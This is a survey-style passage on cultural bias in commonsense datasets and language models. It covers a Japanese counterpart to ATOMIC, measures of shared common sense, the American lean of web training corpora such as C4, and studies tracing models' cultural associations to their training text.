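Ide, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *PHALM*, built a Japanese knowledge graph like ATOMIC from scratch, collecting the events as well as the answers in Japan. On Yahoo! Crowdsourcing, a Japanese platform, 200 workers wrote 257 different everyday events. Three workers per event then wrote what PersonX would have needed to do, what would happen next, and what PersonX would feel before and after. Other workers voted on the answers, and 2,025 of the 2,367 passed.

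The figure of 85.6% is close to the 86.2% that American raters probably gave ATOMIC's answers. The procedures differed, so the closeness may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if people in any country accept most of what others with the same background write.

Ide and colleagues used these answers as examples for HyperCLOVA JP, a Japanese language model, which wrote further events and answers in the same style. The resulting graph has 1,429 events and about 194,550 answers before a final filter. In it, PersonX takes a train to get to the office and presses the switch on the rice cooker before eating a meal. After going to a convenience store, PersonX may leaf through magazines, buy lunch or withdraw money from a cash machine. Ide and colleagues also trained a Japanese version of GPT-2 on the graph as a counterpart to COMET, and Japanese raters accepted 89.3% of its new answers.

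The researchers take the train and the rice cooker as evidence that a graph should be built from scratch for each language rather than translated. A translation would keep some errors. "Dial 911" can be translated into correct Japanese and still be wrong in Japan, where the police number is 110. A translation would also keep ATOMIC's list of events, so anything that rarely appears in English stories and books would still be missing.

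Neither example shows how much a translation would get wrong, though, because Ide and colleagues didn't compare their graph with a translated ATOMIC. Commuting habits also overlap, since many New Yorkers take a train to the office and many Japanese people drive. The Japanese graph also combines ATOMIC's separate relations for intentions and wants, because the researchers found it hard to collect knowledge in Japanese using the original structure. A difference between the two graphs could therefore come from the language or the instructions rather than the workers' habits. To measure the effect of translation, researchers would have to translate a random sample of ATOMIC's triples and ask Japanese raters which ones they accept.

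*mCSQA* (2024), a set of commonsense questions in several languages, rests on the same reasoning. It treats common sense that doesn't depend on a particular culture as probably shared across languages, and common sense that does as something translation can't supply. That division is sensible, but researchers still have to find out how much of a given dataset falls on each side.

HyperCLOVA's part in the Japanese graph also raises the question of whether a language model can stand in for a country's people. The model's answers about what happens next were slightly less likely than the workers' and tended to describe later events. These differences are a reason to treat the 2,025 answers written by people as better evidence of Japanese common sense than the far larger number written by the model, though workers elsewhere might find that the differences don't matter much.

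### How much two Americans share

Differences between countries mean little unless they are larger than the differences between people in the same country. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured how much people in the same country differ. They collected 4,407 claims, including 697 derived from ATOMIC and 581 from ConceptNet, along with proverbs, news statements and political campaign emails. Each of 2,046 Mechanical Turk workers saw 50 claims and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

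The measure combines the two answers. If a share *p* of people agree with a claim, the consensus is *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. The awareness *a* is the share who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The claim's "commonsensicality" is √(*ca*), so it is high only if people agree and know that they agree.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) gives an example from the same data, in which 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country and 21 thought that most others would agree. These answers give a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. By contrast, only 12 of 21 people agreed with the saying that eighty percent of success is showing up, which gives a consensus of 0.14.

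Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who share many beliefs. Liu (2024) gives the results for a sample of 50 claims in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, seminar slides on the study. About 8% of people shared the same responses to a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did for half of them. The test is demanding because each response combines a person's own opinion with their guess about other people's. The result also rests mainly on predictions, since the workers supplied 102,300 of nine million possible ratings and a statistical model filled in the rest.

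These differences arose among workers who all lived in the United States. *Commonsensicality*, an account by Watts's own laboratory, CSSLab, reports surprisingly little variation by race or political leaning. Much of the disagreement seems to be between individuals, so a difference between an American's answer and an Indian's is not necessarily cultural.

A much smaller study, *Reading between the Lines* (2025), compared readers within and between countries by asking people in India, Mexico and the United States to mark the passages they found hard to understand in the same reviews. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People from the same country hardly agreed on which passages were difficult in general, with scores of 0.02 in India, 0.06 in Mexico and 0 in the United States. For passages that were difficult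 for cultural reasons, the scores rose to 0.14, 0.14 and 0.11. Nationality made some difference, but agreement within each country was still low.

Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the American raters into two random halves and calculated each claim's commonsensicality in both. The scores correlated at only 0.60, partly because of chance, since each half had about 12 ratings per claim. A larger international study could use this correlation as a baseline. To show that India and the United States differ, scores from an Indian sample the same size as one of these halves would have to correlate with American scores at clearly less than 0.60.

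The same study suggests that researchers can't simply use language models to simulate the respondents. Across 35 models, the best match with the American scores was 0.43. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus, tended to rate a claim as either fully common sense or not common sense at all, which leaves out the intermediate ratings that reflect disagreement among people.

### How much of ATOMIC would change

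A critic could still doubt that this matters much for ATOMIC, because a large part of the graph consists of inferences that hold in every country, such as that effort tires people and gifts please them. The pilot partly supports this objection, since respondents in all three countries named the bride, the groom and their parents as the important people at a wedding and described mourners as sad.

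Nguyen and colleagues' American raters agreed more about facts than opinions, by 9.4 points on a scale of 100, and more about the physical world than about social life. ATOMIC is mostly about social life, which should make it more contentious. But the raters also agreed more about everyday experience than abstract rules, and more about literal statements than figures of speech. ATOMIC's entries are mostly everyday and literal, which should reduce disagreement.

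The objection is stronger for feelings than for actions. Someone who receives a present is probably pleased in both Jakarta and Chicago, but the Indonesian norm is to put the present aside, so a tail such as "wants to open it" would fit only Chicago. The police number, the coffee filter, the bride's preparations, the train and the rice cooker all concern what people do before or during an event. Researchers picked most of these examples because they show a difference, so the examples can't establish how common such differences are. They do suggest that a check of ATOMIC should start with the relation that covers what PersonX needs to do before an event. Short answers may also explain some of the agreement on feelings, since "sad" leaves out how long people are expected to mourn and whether they should show it.

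No published study appears to measure what share of ATOMIC varies between cultures. The studies above can't be used to estimate it, because each began with material that was likely to vary. Acharya and colleagues chose rituals, and Madhusudan's team kept only questions with a cultural basis. *Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (2024) started from 200 benchmark questions whose official answers its first author expected Ghanaians to reject. The mismatch of about a third between Indian regions is probably too high for ATOMIC as a whole, since so much of the graph is about feelings and simple effects. But the share could still be higher than a third, because the United States may differ from India more than one Indian region differs from another.

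Even if only 5% of ATOMIC's triples depended on the country, that would be about 44,000 triples.

Whiting and Watts's data already include American ratings of 697 statements from ATOMIC. To complete the experiment, researchers could put the same statements to people in India, Nigeria or Japan and count how often the majority's verdict changes. They would then subtract the number of changes between two random groups of Americans. If the 697 statements are a fair sample of ATOMIC and a tenth of the verdicts changed, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

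## Why English web text leans towards the United States

Crowdworkers supplied only part of COMET's knowledge. Its language model was trained on a large body of English text, its pretraining corpus, before it was trained on any triples. That text matters most for events that ATOMIC's workers never described. Hwang and colleagues tested later versions of COMET only on heads absent from the training triples, so anything those models had learned about the heads themselves came from pretraining. They suggest that triples may mainly teach a model to express knowledge it already has, which they compare to giving the model an interface.

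### The text behind GPT, GPT-2 and BART

The first COMET used GPT, which OpenAI trained on novels rather than ordinary web pages. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues chose BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance, because they wanted long unbroken passages. The novelists' nationality played no part in the choice. Romance novels are a reasonable source of everyday knowledge because they describe many dinners, quarrels and weddings, but these tend to be the kinds familiar to the novels' authors and readers.

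Hwang's team later built COMET on GPT-2 and BART. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, assembled a dataset of web pages called WebText. They took pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, provided the post had received at least three votes, as a cheap sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or funny. The 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents, after the team removed Wikipedia. In effect, Reddit's users chose the corpus. In 2016, 71% of them were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29, according to figures cited by Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*

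Because WebText, GPT-2's training data, is unavailable, Gururangan and colleagues examined OpenWebText, a public reconstruction. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian are the largest sources, with 1.5% of documents each, ahead of the Washington Post and the New York Times. Among the ten largest sites, American ones account for about 4.8% of all documents and British ones for 3.8%. GPT-2's training text therefore leans towards both the American and British press, rather than towards the United States alone.

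BART's developers reused the training text of an earlier model, RoBERTa. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the parts of that text as the collection of novels used to train GPT, English Wikipedia, news articles, OpenWebText (a close copy of GPT-2's web pages) and Stories (a further selection from the web). English Wikipedia also leans towards the United States, as seven of the ten people it mentions most are US presidents.

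No published study appears to have measured how much of the text in these exact mixtures comes from each country. The most detailed measurements are of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers built for a different model, T5. C4 began as a raw copy of the web and went through several filters, so it shows where a lean towards the United States can enter.

### Which pages exist, and where they are hosted

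C4 and most later corpora start from data collected by Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies part of the public web. English made up 42.08% of a Common Crawl release from late 2025, followed by Russian at 6.48%, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025). The same paper takes this as a sign that the training data of major commercial models are mostly American, but English text could also come from Lagos or Delhi. For this reason, *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of language datasets, treats language as weak evidence of country.

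Dodge and colleagues looked for better evidence in server locations. They took a random sample of 175,000 page addresses from C4 and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%.

All four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Even if India had only 50 million, that would be one for every six in the United States, which has roughly 300 million. But India has only one page for every 29 American pages.

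Web pages are often hosted outside their author's country, though. A bakery in Lagos may rent server space from an American company, and large sites keep copies in several countries, so a researcher in Seattle may reach the American copy of an Indian newspaper. Both effects inflate the American count. The figures for Nigeria and Pakistan are so low that they probably reflect where sites are hosted more than who writes in English.

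Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, avoided this problem by using what website owners write about themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from Common Crawl and used a program to pick out the places named there. The program found at least one country for 63.2% of the sites, and the researchers labelled each of those sites with the country it named most often. When they checked 200 pages by hand, the label matched the owner's home or origin for about four in five.

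The United States and the United Kingdom together account for most of the labelled sites. India comes third, ahead of Canada and Australia, which is higher than the server count would suggest, but Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines are not in the top ten. The method has its own bias because it covers only people and organisations that run a website and describe themselves on it, so it would miss a Nigerian who posts mainly on Facebook.

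The American share of pages can also differ from the American share of everyday knowledge, because patents and military sites add to the first but contain little about everyday life. The largest single source of text in C4 is Google's patent site, and some of its patents are machine translations from other languages. C4 has nearly 34 million tokens (words or punctuation marks) from American military sites, about 28 times as many as from the British armed forces and defence ministry.

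### The language filter

To make an English corpus, developers run a program that estimates how likely each page is to be in English, then discard pages that score below a threshold (0.99 for C4). A recipe from Chennai that lists its ingredients in both English and Tamil could fail this test even if all its instructions are in English.

Lucy and colleagues tested four of these programs on a sample page from each website. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Many East Asian sites are product catalogues, which score badly in every region, but Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four programs after the researchers controlled for topic and length. When they read the rejected paragraphs, they found that some pages were rejected because they were in two languages, and others because their English was full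 of names of people, products and places that the programs misclassified as another language.

CLD2 removed only about one page in twenty overall, so its effect is smaller than one might expect from the ratio of 2.4. However, the study included only pages that had already passed a looser English test, so the full effect of language filtering on Asian English is probably larger than these results show.

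### Quality filters and a list of banned words

Developers next remove text they consider poor. Some use simple rules about length, repetition and common English words. Lucy and colleagues applied the rules used for the language model Gopher, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, 30% from Southern Asia and 26% from Northern America.

These differences are too small to explain India's small share of C4. If Indians wrote one English page for every six American ones, in line with the estimate above, removing 30% of the Indian pages and 26% of the American ones would change the ratio only to about one for every 6.3. Dodge and colleagues counted one for every 29. Most of the gap must come from who publishes web pages, which ones Common Crawl copies, and the flaws of counting servers.

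Quality filters have a stronger effect on subject matter. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier, which scores a text by the estimated probability that it is of high quality, and applied it to 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Pieces about Christmas, clothes and holidays scored about 6 points lower than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by another 5.

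Customs differ most visibly in food and holidays, and people tend to describe their own in the first person. The classifier would give a lower score to a student who writes "we always open one present on Christmas Eve", both for the topic and for the first person. The newspapers were all American, so the experiment can't show how the classifier scores writing by a student in Accra. It does suggest that this kind of filter removes descriptions of daily life in every country, leaving a larger share of news and encyclopaedia articles.

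Lucy and colleagues found something similar among individuals. They scored pages with a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% removed 21% of the pages by people who call themselves wedding planners and 20% of those by people who call themselves "momma". Topic generally affected the quality classifiers' scores more than continent did, and they found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth.

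Within the United States, school newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas also tended to score higher, though each effect was modest. For example, where local house prices were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher.

C4's developers also discarded every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and slurs, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on 60 million tweets and American census data. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages are in White-aligned English and 0.07% are in African American English.

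The list was not the main reason for that last figure. If the list removed 42% of such pages, they would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without it. The figure is low partly because the model learned from tweets and would classify a Black lawyer's blog in standard English as White-aligned. The result is a better measure of which styles of English are in C4 than of how many Black Americans wrote text in it.

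### Spelling, and what has changed since C4

A text's wording is another clue to its origin, and it doesn't depend on servers. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary, and counted both in six corpora. They also developed a broader measure that compares how common a text's two- to five-word phrases are in American and British books. It correctly classified 93% of 1,500 test passages from HuffPost's American news and the BBC's coverage of England.

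| Corpus | American share of spellings | American share of vocabulary | American share on the broader measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (the novels behind GPT) | 86.8% | 75.0% | 79.9% |
| Wikipedia, 2024 | 72.9% | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| C4 | 75.1% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| RefinedWeb, 2023 | 77.3% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| RedPajama, 2024 (sample) | 76.0% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.3% | 67.8% | 75.1% |

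The novels are the most American of the six, so the first COMET may have started with a stronger American lean than the versions built on web text. The newer web corpora are about as American as C4. The smaller datasets that developers use to turn language models into chatbots also lean American. Across 21 of these, 76.2% of the forms were American, and the share reached 86.9% in one category of safety data.

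These percentages describe spelling conventions, not authors' nationalities. Indians and Nigerians mostly learn British spelling, so their writing is part of the "British" quarter of C4. Filipinos mostly learn American spelling, and anyone whose spell-checker is set to American English may write "color". Spelling and server location probably both overstate the number of American authors, for unrelated reasons. The United States still ranks first in the self-descriptions collected by Lucy and colleagues, which rely on neither.

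Other findings about C4 apply less well to current corpora. C4 came from a single Common Crawl release in April 2019 and has 156 billion tokens. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that the English part of FineWeb, a widely used successor, draws on releases from mid-2013 to mid-2025 and has more than 15 trillion tokens. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), FineWeb's developers screened out adult content with a list of web addresses. They also identified English text with a different program from C4's and set the threshold at 0.65. The rates at which African American English was removed from C4 therefore can't be assumed to apply to FineWeb.

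Corpus size also matters. If Nigerian pages made up the same small share of both corpora, FineWeb would still contain nearly a hundred times as much Nigerian text. A newer model could then contain far more information about Nigerian customs and still default to American ones when a prompt doesn't mention a country.

### Customs that nobody needs to explain

Even a corpus with the right number of authors from each country would distort their customs, because people rarely write down what their readers already know, a tendency called reporting bias. A Japanese novelist has little reason to mention that a character took off her shoes at the front door, and most Japanese novelists write in Japanese, so the language filter removes their work anyway. An American who has just moved to Osaka may well blog about the custom. English text about it is therefore likely to come largely from people who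 find it remarkable.

Reporting bias affects American customs too, since an American story may leave out the tip. But there are so many American stories that some will mention a tip in passing, usually without saying that this happens in the United States. The Japanese custom is more likely to appear in a sentence that begins "In Japan". A model trained on both would tend to learn the American custom as general behaviour and the Japanese one as specific to Japan.

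The countries named in image captions are a poor guide to who wrote them. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports that captions in CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images, name Iceland most often, at 10.2%, just ahead of the United States at 10.0%. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people. Repeated websites may be part of the reason, as the paper suggests, and tourists' photographs may be another. In another collection, LAION-400M, captions name China most often, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). An American who photographs her own kitchen has no reason to write "USA" in the caption, so these counts probably understate how much of the material is American.

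None of the studies of C4 and its successors measured how often descriptions of a custom come from outsiders. Lucy and colleagues' data would allow a rough test, because they link a sample page from each website to the country of the website's owner. Researchers could search those pages for a custom such as removing shoes and count how many of the writers live where people follow it.

Sap and colleagues avoided much of this bias in ATOMIC by asking people directly, but the models they trained on ATOMIC used GloVe and ELMo, word representations that other researchers had learned from large collections of text. COMET relied on such text even more heavily because the whole model had been pretrained. For "PersonX makes coffee", the workers' answers can make up for what writers omit. If no worker answered a question about a Yoruba naming ceremony, COMET depends on whatever novelists, journalists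 and Reddit users wrote about one.

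## How often a concept appears in text, and what a model then says about it

A model could answer equally well about two cultures even if its training text covers one far more than the other. It might learn what Yemenis eat from a few hundred good pages as well as it learns what Mexicans eat from a hundred thousand. Testing this requires a model whose training text researchers can search, which rules out most well-known models. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) uses OLMo-7B, an open language model, because its training corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable.

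The researchers gave the model the start of a description, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and had it finish the sentence. A similar prompt about clothing ended with "is probably wearing". For each of 110 nationalities, they collected 300 completions on food and 300 on clothing, using "he", "she" and "my neighbor" for a third of each set. Another language model then extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments from the completions.

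### Tracing biryani to its documents

When a model writes that an Indian neighbour likes biryani, it may have learned the connection from text about Indian food, or it may name biryani whatever the neighbour's culture. The MEMOED method distinguishes these cases by counting training documents.

A document counts as evidence for the link if India is prominent in it and it mentions India close enough to biryani. To measure prominence, the method compares *T*, the number of times the document names India or Indians, with *O*, the number of times it names any other culture:

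signal-to-noise ratio = log₂(*T* / (*O* + ε))

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A recipe page with six mentions of India and two of Pakistan has a ratio of log₂ 3, or about 1.6. A ratio of zero or above means that India comes up at least as often as all other cultures combined. Such a page counts if "biryani" and a mention of India are within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch of text OLMo-7B can process at once. A page with two mentions of India and three of other countries has a ratio of about −0.6. Pages between −1 and 0 count only if "biryani" and a mention of India are at most two sentences apart. A travel page that names India once and other countries four times has a ratio of −2 and doesn't count.

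A culture's contribution score is the number of documents that count for that culture divided by the number that contain "biryani". Suppose 100,000 documents contain the word and 30,000 of them count for India. India's score is then 0.30. The method repeats the calculation for every culture for which the model generated biryani. Suppose there are 20 such cultures, and that Pakistan scores 0.06 and the other 18 score 0.01 each.

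To test whether India stands out, the method calculates its z-score, the number of standard deviations its score lies above the average. The 20 scores have an average of 0.027 and a standard deviation of about 0.064, so India's z-score is (0.30 − 0.027) / 0.064, or 4.3. Pakistan's is 0.5. The threshold is 2.6, so the method would class biryani as memorised for India and for no other country. The real counts gave the same result for India, while roast turkey failed the test. If the model generated an item for five cultures or fewer, the item counts as memorised for the culture with the highest score, as long as that score exceeds 1/110.

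This rule works against foods and clothes that several countries share. If four countries had equal scores for a dish, they would pass only if the model had also generated the dish for at least 28 other countries, all with scores of zero. An item generated for six or seven cultures can't pass, because no value in such a small set can be 2.6 standard deviations above the average. In the results, the hijab is classed as memorised for Iran but not for Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Indonesia, and biryani for a Pakistani neighbour is classed as borrowed from India, although it is a familiar dish in Pakistan.

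### Mostly chicken, rice and shirts

This method traces 46% of the distinct foods and 26% of the distinct garments to memorised associations. Li, Goel and colleagues sorted most of the others into three more types. One of these has two sources, so it appears in two rows below.

| Type of association | Examples | Share of different foods / garments | Share of food / clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
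| Memorised: the text ties the item to this culture | Miso soup, pho, yukata | 46% / 26% | 4.1% / 0.8% |
| Diffuse: generated for at least half of the 110 cultures | Chicken, rice, jeans | 4% / 11% | 79.2% / 91.1% |
| Cross-culture: memorised for a different culture | A kimono for a South Korean | Included in the first row | 11% / 4% |
| Weak, from a memorised item | "Robe", from kimono | 31% / 32% | 4.9% / 3.1% |
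| Weak, from a diffuse item | "Black t-shirt", "rice with meat" | 8% / 33% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

The two percentages are very different because one column counts each different food once and the other counts every answer. In the list of different foods, pho counts as much as rice, even if the model generated pho twice and rice thousands of times. Memorised foods make up only about one in 25 answers. Generic answers aren't necessarily wrong, since many Indonesians do eat rice for dinner, but they contain almost no information about Indonesia.

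Memorised foods made up 42% of the answers for Mexico, almost 30% for India, 11.5% for China and none for Trinidad and Tobago. Of the 110 cultures, 65 had no memorised garment. Yemen was one of them, and about 21% of its clothing answers were garments memorised for other cultures.

The model's clothing answers for the United States were among the most generic, with about 96% diffuse and only 3% memorised, even though the country appears in Dolma more often than almost any other. This is probably because jeans and T-shirts are ordinary American clothes and the model also generates them for everyone else. MEMOED would class these garments as diffuse whether they reflect an American default or a worldwide habit, so it can't distinguish the two.

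To check the method, the researchers asked 257 people born in eight countries and living in the United States which items were emblematic of their culture. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the method's classification scored 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food. In some disagreements, the method's links reflected what people really wear. It linked business suits to Japan and Western-style bridal gowns to India, which are worn in those countries but aren't national emblems.

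### What frequency predicts

Li, Goel and colleagues compared these results with counts from Dolma using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Count in the corpus | Behaviour of the model | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention a culture | Number of memorised items for that culture | 0.67 | 0.54 |
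| Frequency of a diffuse item relative to memorised ones | Number of cultures for which the model generates it | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Documents that mention a culture and the topic | How often its memorised items appear in answers about others | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Documents that mention a culture and the topic | Share of its answers that borrow from others | −0.52 | −0.10 |

These figures fit the idea that a model names distinctive foods and clothes for frequently mentioned cultures, repeats them for rarely mentioned ones, and replaces both with very common words. Almost all the diffuse garments appear in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. Weak associations are the exception, because their number had little or no relation to the number of memorised items.

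However, the first correlation is partly a product of the method. If few documents mention a culture, few can link foods to it, so even a correct answer may not count as memorised. For example, Trinidadians eat doubles, a street food of curried chickpeas and fried bread. If OLMo-7B had given that answer, the method would probably have failed to link the word to Trinidad, because so many pages use it for tennis. Trinidad's score of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model hasn't learned about Trinidadian food.

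The correlation for diffuse items avoids this problem because it uses only a word's frequency and the number of nationalities the model attaches it to. But the correlation could also arise because people in most countries eat chicken and wear shirts, which would make these words both common in text and correct for many nationalities.

The researchers suspect that borrowing happens when documents discuss two cultures together. They examined four items, and this explanation is plausible for some pairs of countries. For example, the pages that mention biryani, India and Bangladesh are about restaurants and recipes. But the main keywords in pages that mention the kimono, Japan and El Salvador include "laptop", "dell" and "indigo", so a model is unlikely to have learned much about Salvadoran clothing from them.

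### Names that are also ordinary words

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models do not do best on the most common names, so frequency is not all that matters. Their test set, CAMeL-2, contains 58,086 Arab and Western names of places, people, dishes and other things, in both Arabic and English. In the main test, a model reads a short passage based on a social media post and has to pick out the name. For example, a sheikh receives a delegation from a certain town, and the model has to identify the town. Naous and Xu put Arab and Western names into the same passages so that the surrounding text favors neither group.

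In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones, a gap of 14.9 percentage points. In English, the gap was 1.3 points. The gap in Arabic was almost as large for women's names (14.0 points) but below one point for food, and the model did slightly better on Arab authors than on Western ones.

Naous and Xu then counted how often the Arab names occur in mC4, a multilingual web corpus they used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Models did best on names that occur roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They did worse on some kinds of names that occur fewer than ten times, as one would expect. But they also did worse on names that occur more than a million times, especially in Arabic.

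Many of these very common names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, an Arab rice dish, also means "flipped" in Arabic. Even if the word appears a million times in a model's training text, most of those uses may be the adjective. "Lasagna" has only one meaning in either language. Writing the Arab name in English letters removes the ambiguity, because "Makloube" isn't an English word. English also has a few misleading names, such as the Dutch baby, which is a pancake.

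Capital letters also help, because they distinguish the name "Mark" from the verb "mark" in English, whereas Arabic has no capitals. Naous and Xu measured how much common names vary in their grammatical role, using a scale on which a word that is always a noun scores 0 bits and one that is a noun half the time and an adjective the other half scores 1. Personal names averaged 0.80 bits in Arabic and 0.10 in English, or 0.27 in English without the capitals.

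Place names provided the clearest test. Some Arab towns have names that are also Arabic words, while others kept names from older languages, as Beirut did from Phoenician. The researchers looked up the 100 most frequent places in each Arab country in an Arabic dictionary to see which names were also words. Models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on these ambiguous names, but most came close to 90% on the others. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on Western places in Arabic was also near 90%. Much of the apparent preference for Western places is therefore difficulty with ambiguous words.

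Words from other languages add to the confusion. Persian and Urdu use the Arabic script, and the Arabic name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks the same as a Persian word for "weight". Accuracy was lower on Arab places and foods whose names appeared more often in text in these other languages.

### Tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Developers usually build the model's list of tokens, called its vocabulary, by merging letters that often occur together, so a very common word becomes a single token and a rare one stays in several pieces. Naous and Xu found that models were least accurate on single-token names, particularly those that were also ordinary words. The problem was most visible in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on single-token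 names.

The researchers explain that the dish and the adjective enter the model as the same token, so only the surrounding words distinguish them. The same is true of a longer word, which splits into the same pieces whichever meaning it has. Models may do worse on single-token names simply because these are the most common words and have the most uses other than as names. The models with large vocabularies also differed from the rest in training data and size, so the effect of vocabulary is less certain than the effect of word senses.

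### Would more text cure the bias?

More Arabic text should help with names that models have hardly seen. It might do little for common names, because it would also add ordinary uses of words like *makloube*. When tested in Arabic, AceGPT-v2-70B, a Llama-3 model with further training on Arabic, did 9.1 points better on Arab foods than on Western ones, but still did 11.4 points worse on Arab places than on Western ones.

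The small gap in English is only limited reassurance, because a model can find a town's name in a passage without knowing anything about the town. Naous and Xu also gave models sentences that only an Arab name would suit, and checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to Western names. Models generally made fewer of these errors in English than in Arabic, but they had trouble with food and drink in both. Arabic word senses can't explain the errors in English, but a shortage of text about Arab food is still a plausible cause.

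A local language can be a good source of cultural knowledge even when models answer less accurately in it. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages on general questions and on questions about the local culture. The models did better in English on the general questions. After the researchers subtracted this advantage from the results on cultural questions, the models did better in the local language in 98% of cases. The method may exaggerate the effect, because the general questions were translated into the local languages and the cultural questions were translated into English. Translation errors would therefore have favoured English on the general questions and the local language on the cultural ones.

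Asking a model questions in another language does not make it neutral either. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking in Chinese shifted the bias towards East Asia.

### "Traditional" clothes

Models also describe some cultures differently from others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CULTURE-GEN*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B similar prompts about neighbours on eight topics, including music and exercise. For Asian, Eastern European and African-Islamic countries, the models often put "traditional" before their answers, most clearly for clothing. Up to 30% of Llama-2-13B's answers and nearly all of GPT-4's either did this or repeated the nationality, so the share with "traditional" alone may be lower. Answers about English-speaking, Latin American and Nordic countries had the fewest such markers.

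The models also explained some items in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)" for an Algerian neighbour, though an Algerian reader wouldn't need the explanation. Reporting bias could produce both habits, since much of the English text about harira is probably written for people who have never eaten it. Naming a nationality in the prompt also invites a distinctive answer, but the prompt was the same for every country, so this can't explain why the models treated some regions differently.

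GPT-4 and OLMo-7B thus failed in opposite ways. OLMo-7B mostly described neighbours of every nationality as wearing shirts and jeans, while GPT-4 described many of them as wearing national dress. An Algerian, for example, may well own both. The real difference between the models is probably smaller, because the garment-extraction procedure discards phrases like "traditional clothing" that don't name a particular item.

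Models also seem to learn cuisines as separate labels. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) asked eight models the same questions about 170 countries and measured how similar the answers were. Neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes, but the models treated national food much as they treated currency, as something unique to each country. Larger models weren't reliably better, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

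Li, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether models generate a wider range of items for cultures that appear more often in text. They counted documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training data. The rank correlation was positive for Mistral-7B on six of the eight topics, reaching at most 0.35, but negative for Llama-2-13B on all eight. The researchers suggest that a correction they applied only to Mistral-7B may partly explain the difference. Because RedPajama isn't the training data of any of the three models, these results are only weak evidence for or against the findings from OLMo-7B.

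### From correlation to cause

The MEMOED results come from one family of models and two topics. Li, Goel and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on a later version, OLMo-7B-0424, and found correlations of 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing between a culture's frequency and the number of its memorised items. They checked only ten cultures, chosen because the model had generated very many or very few different items for them.

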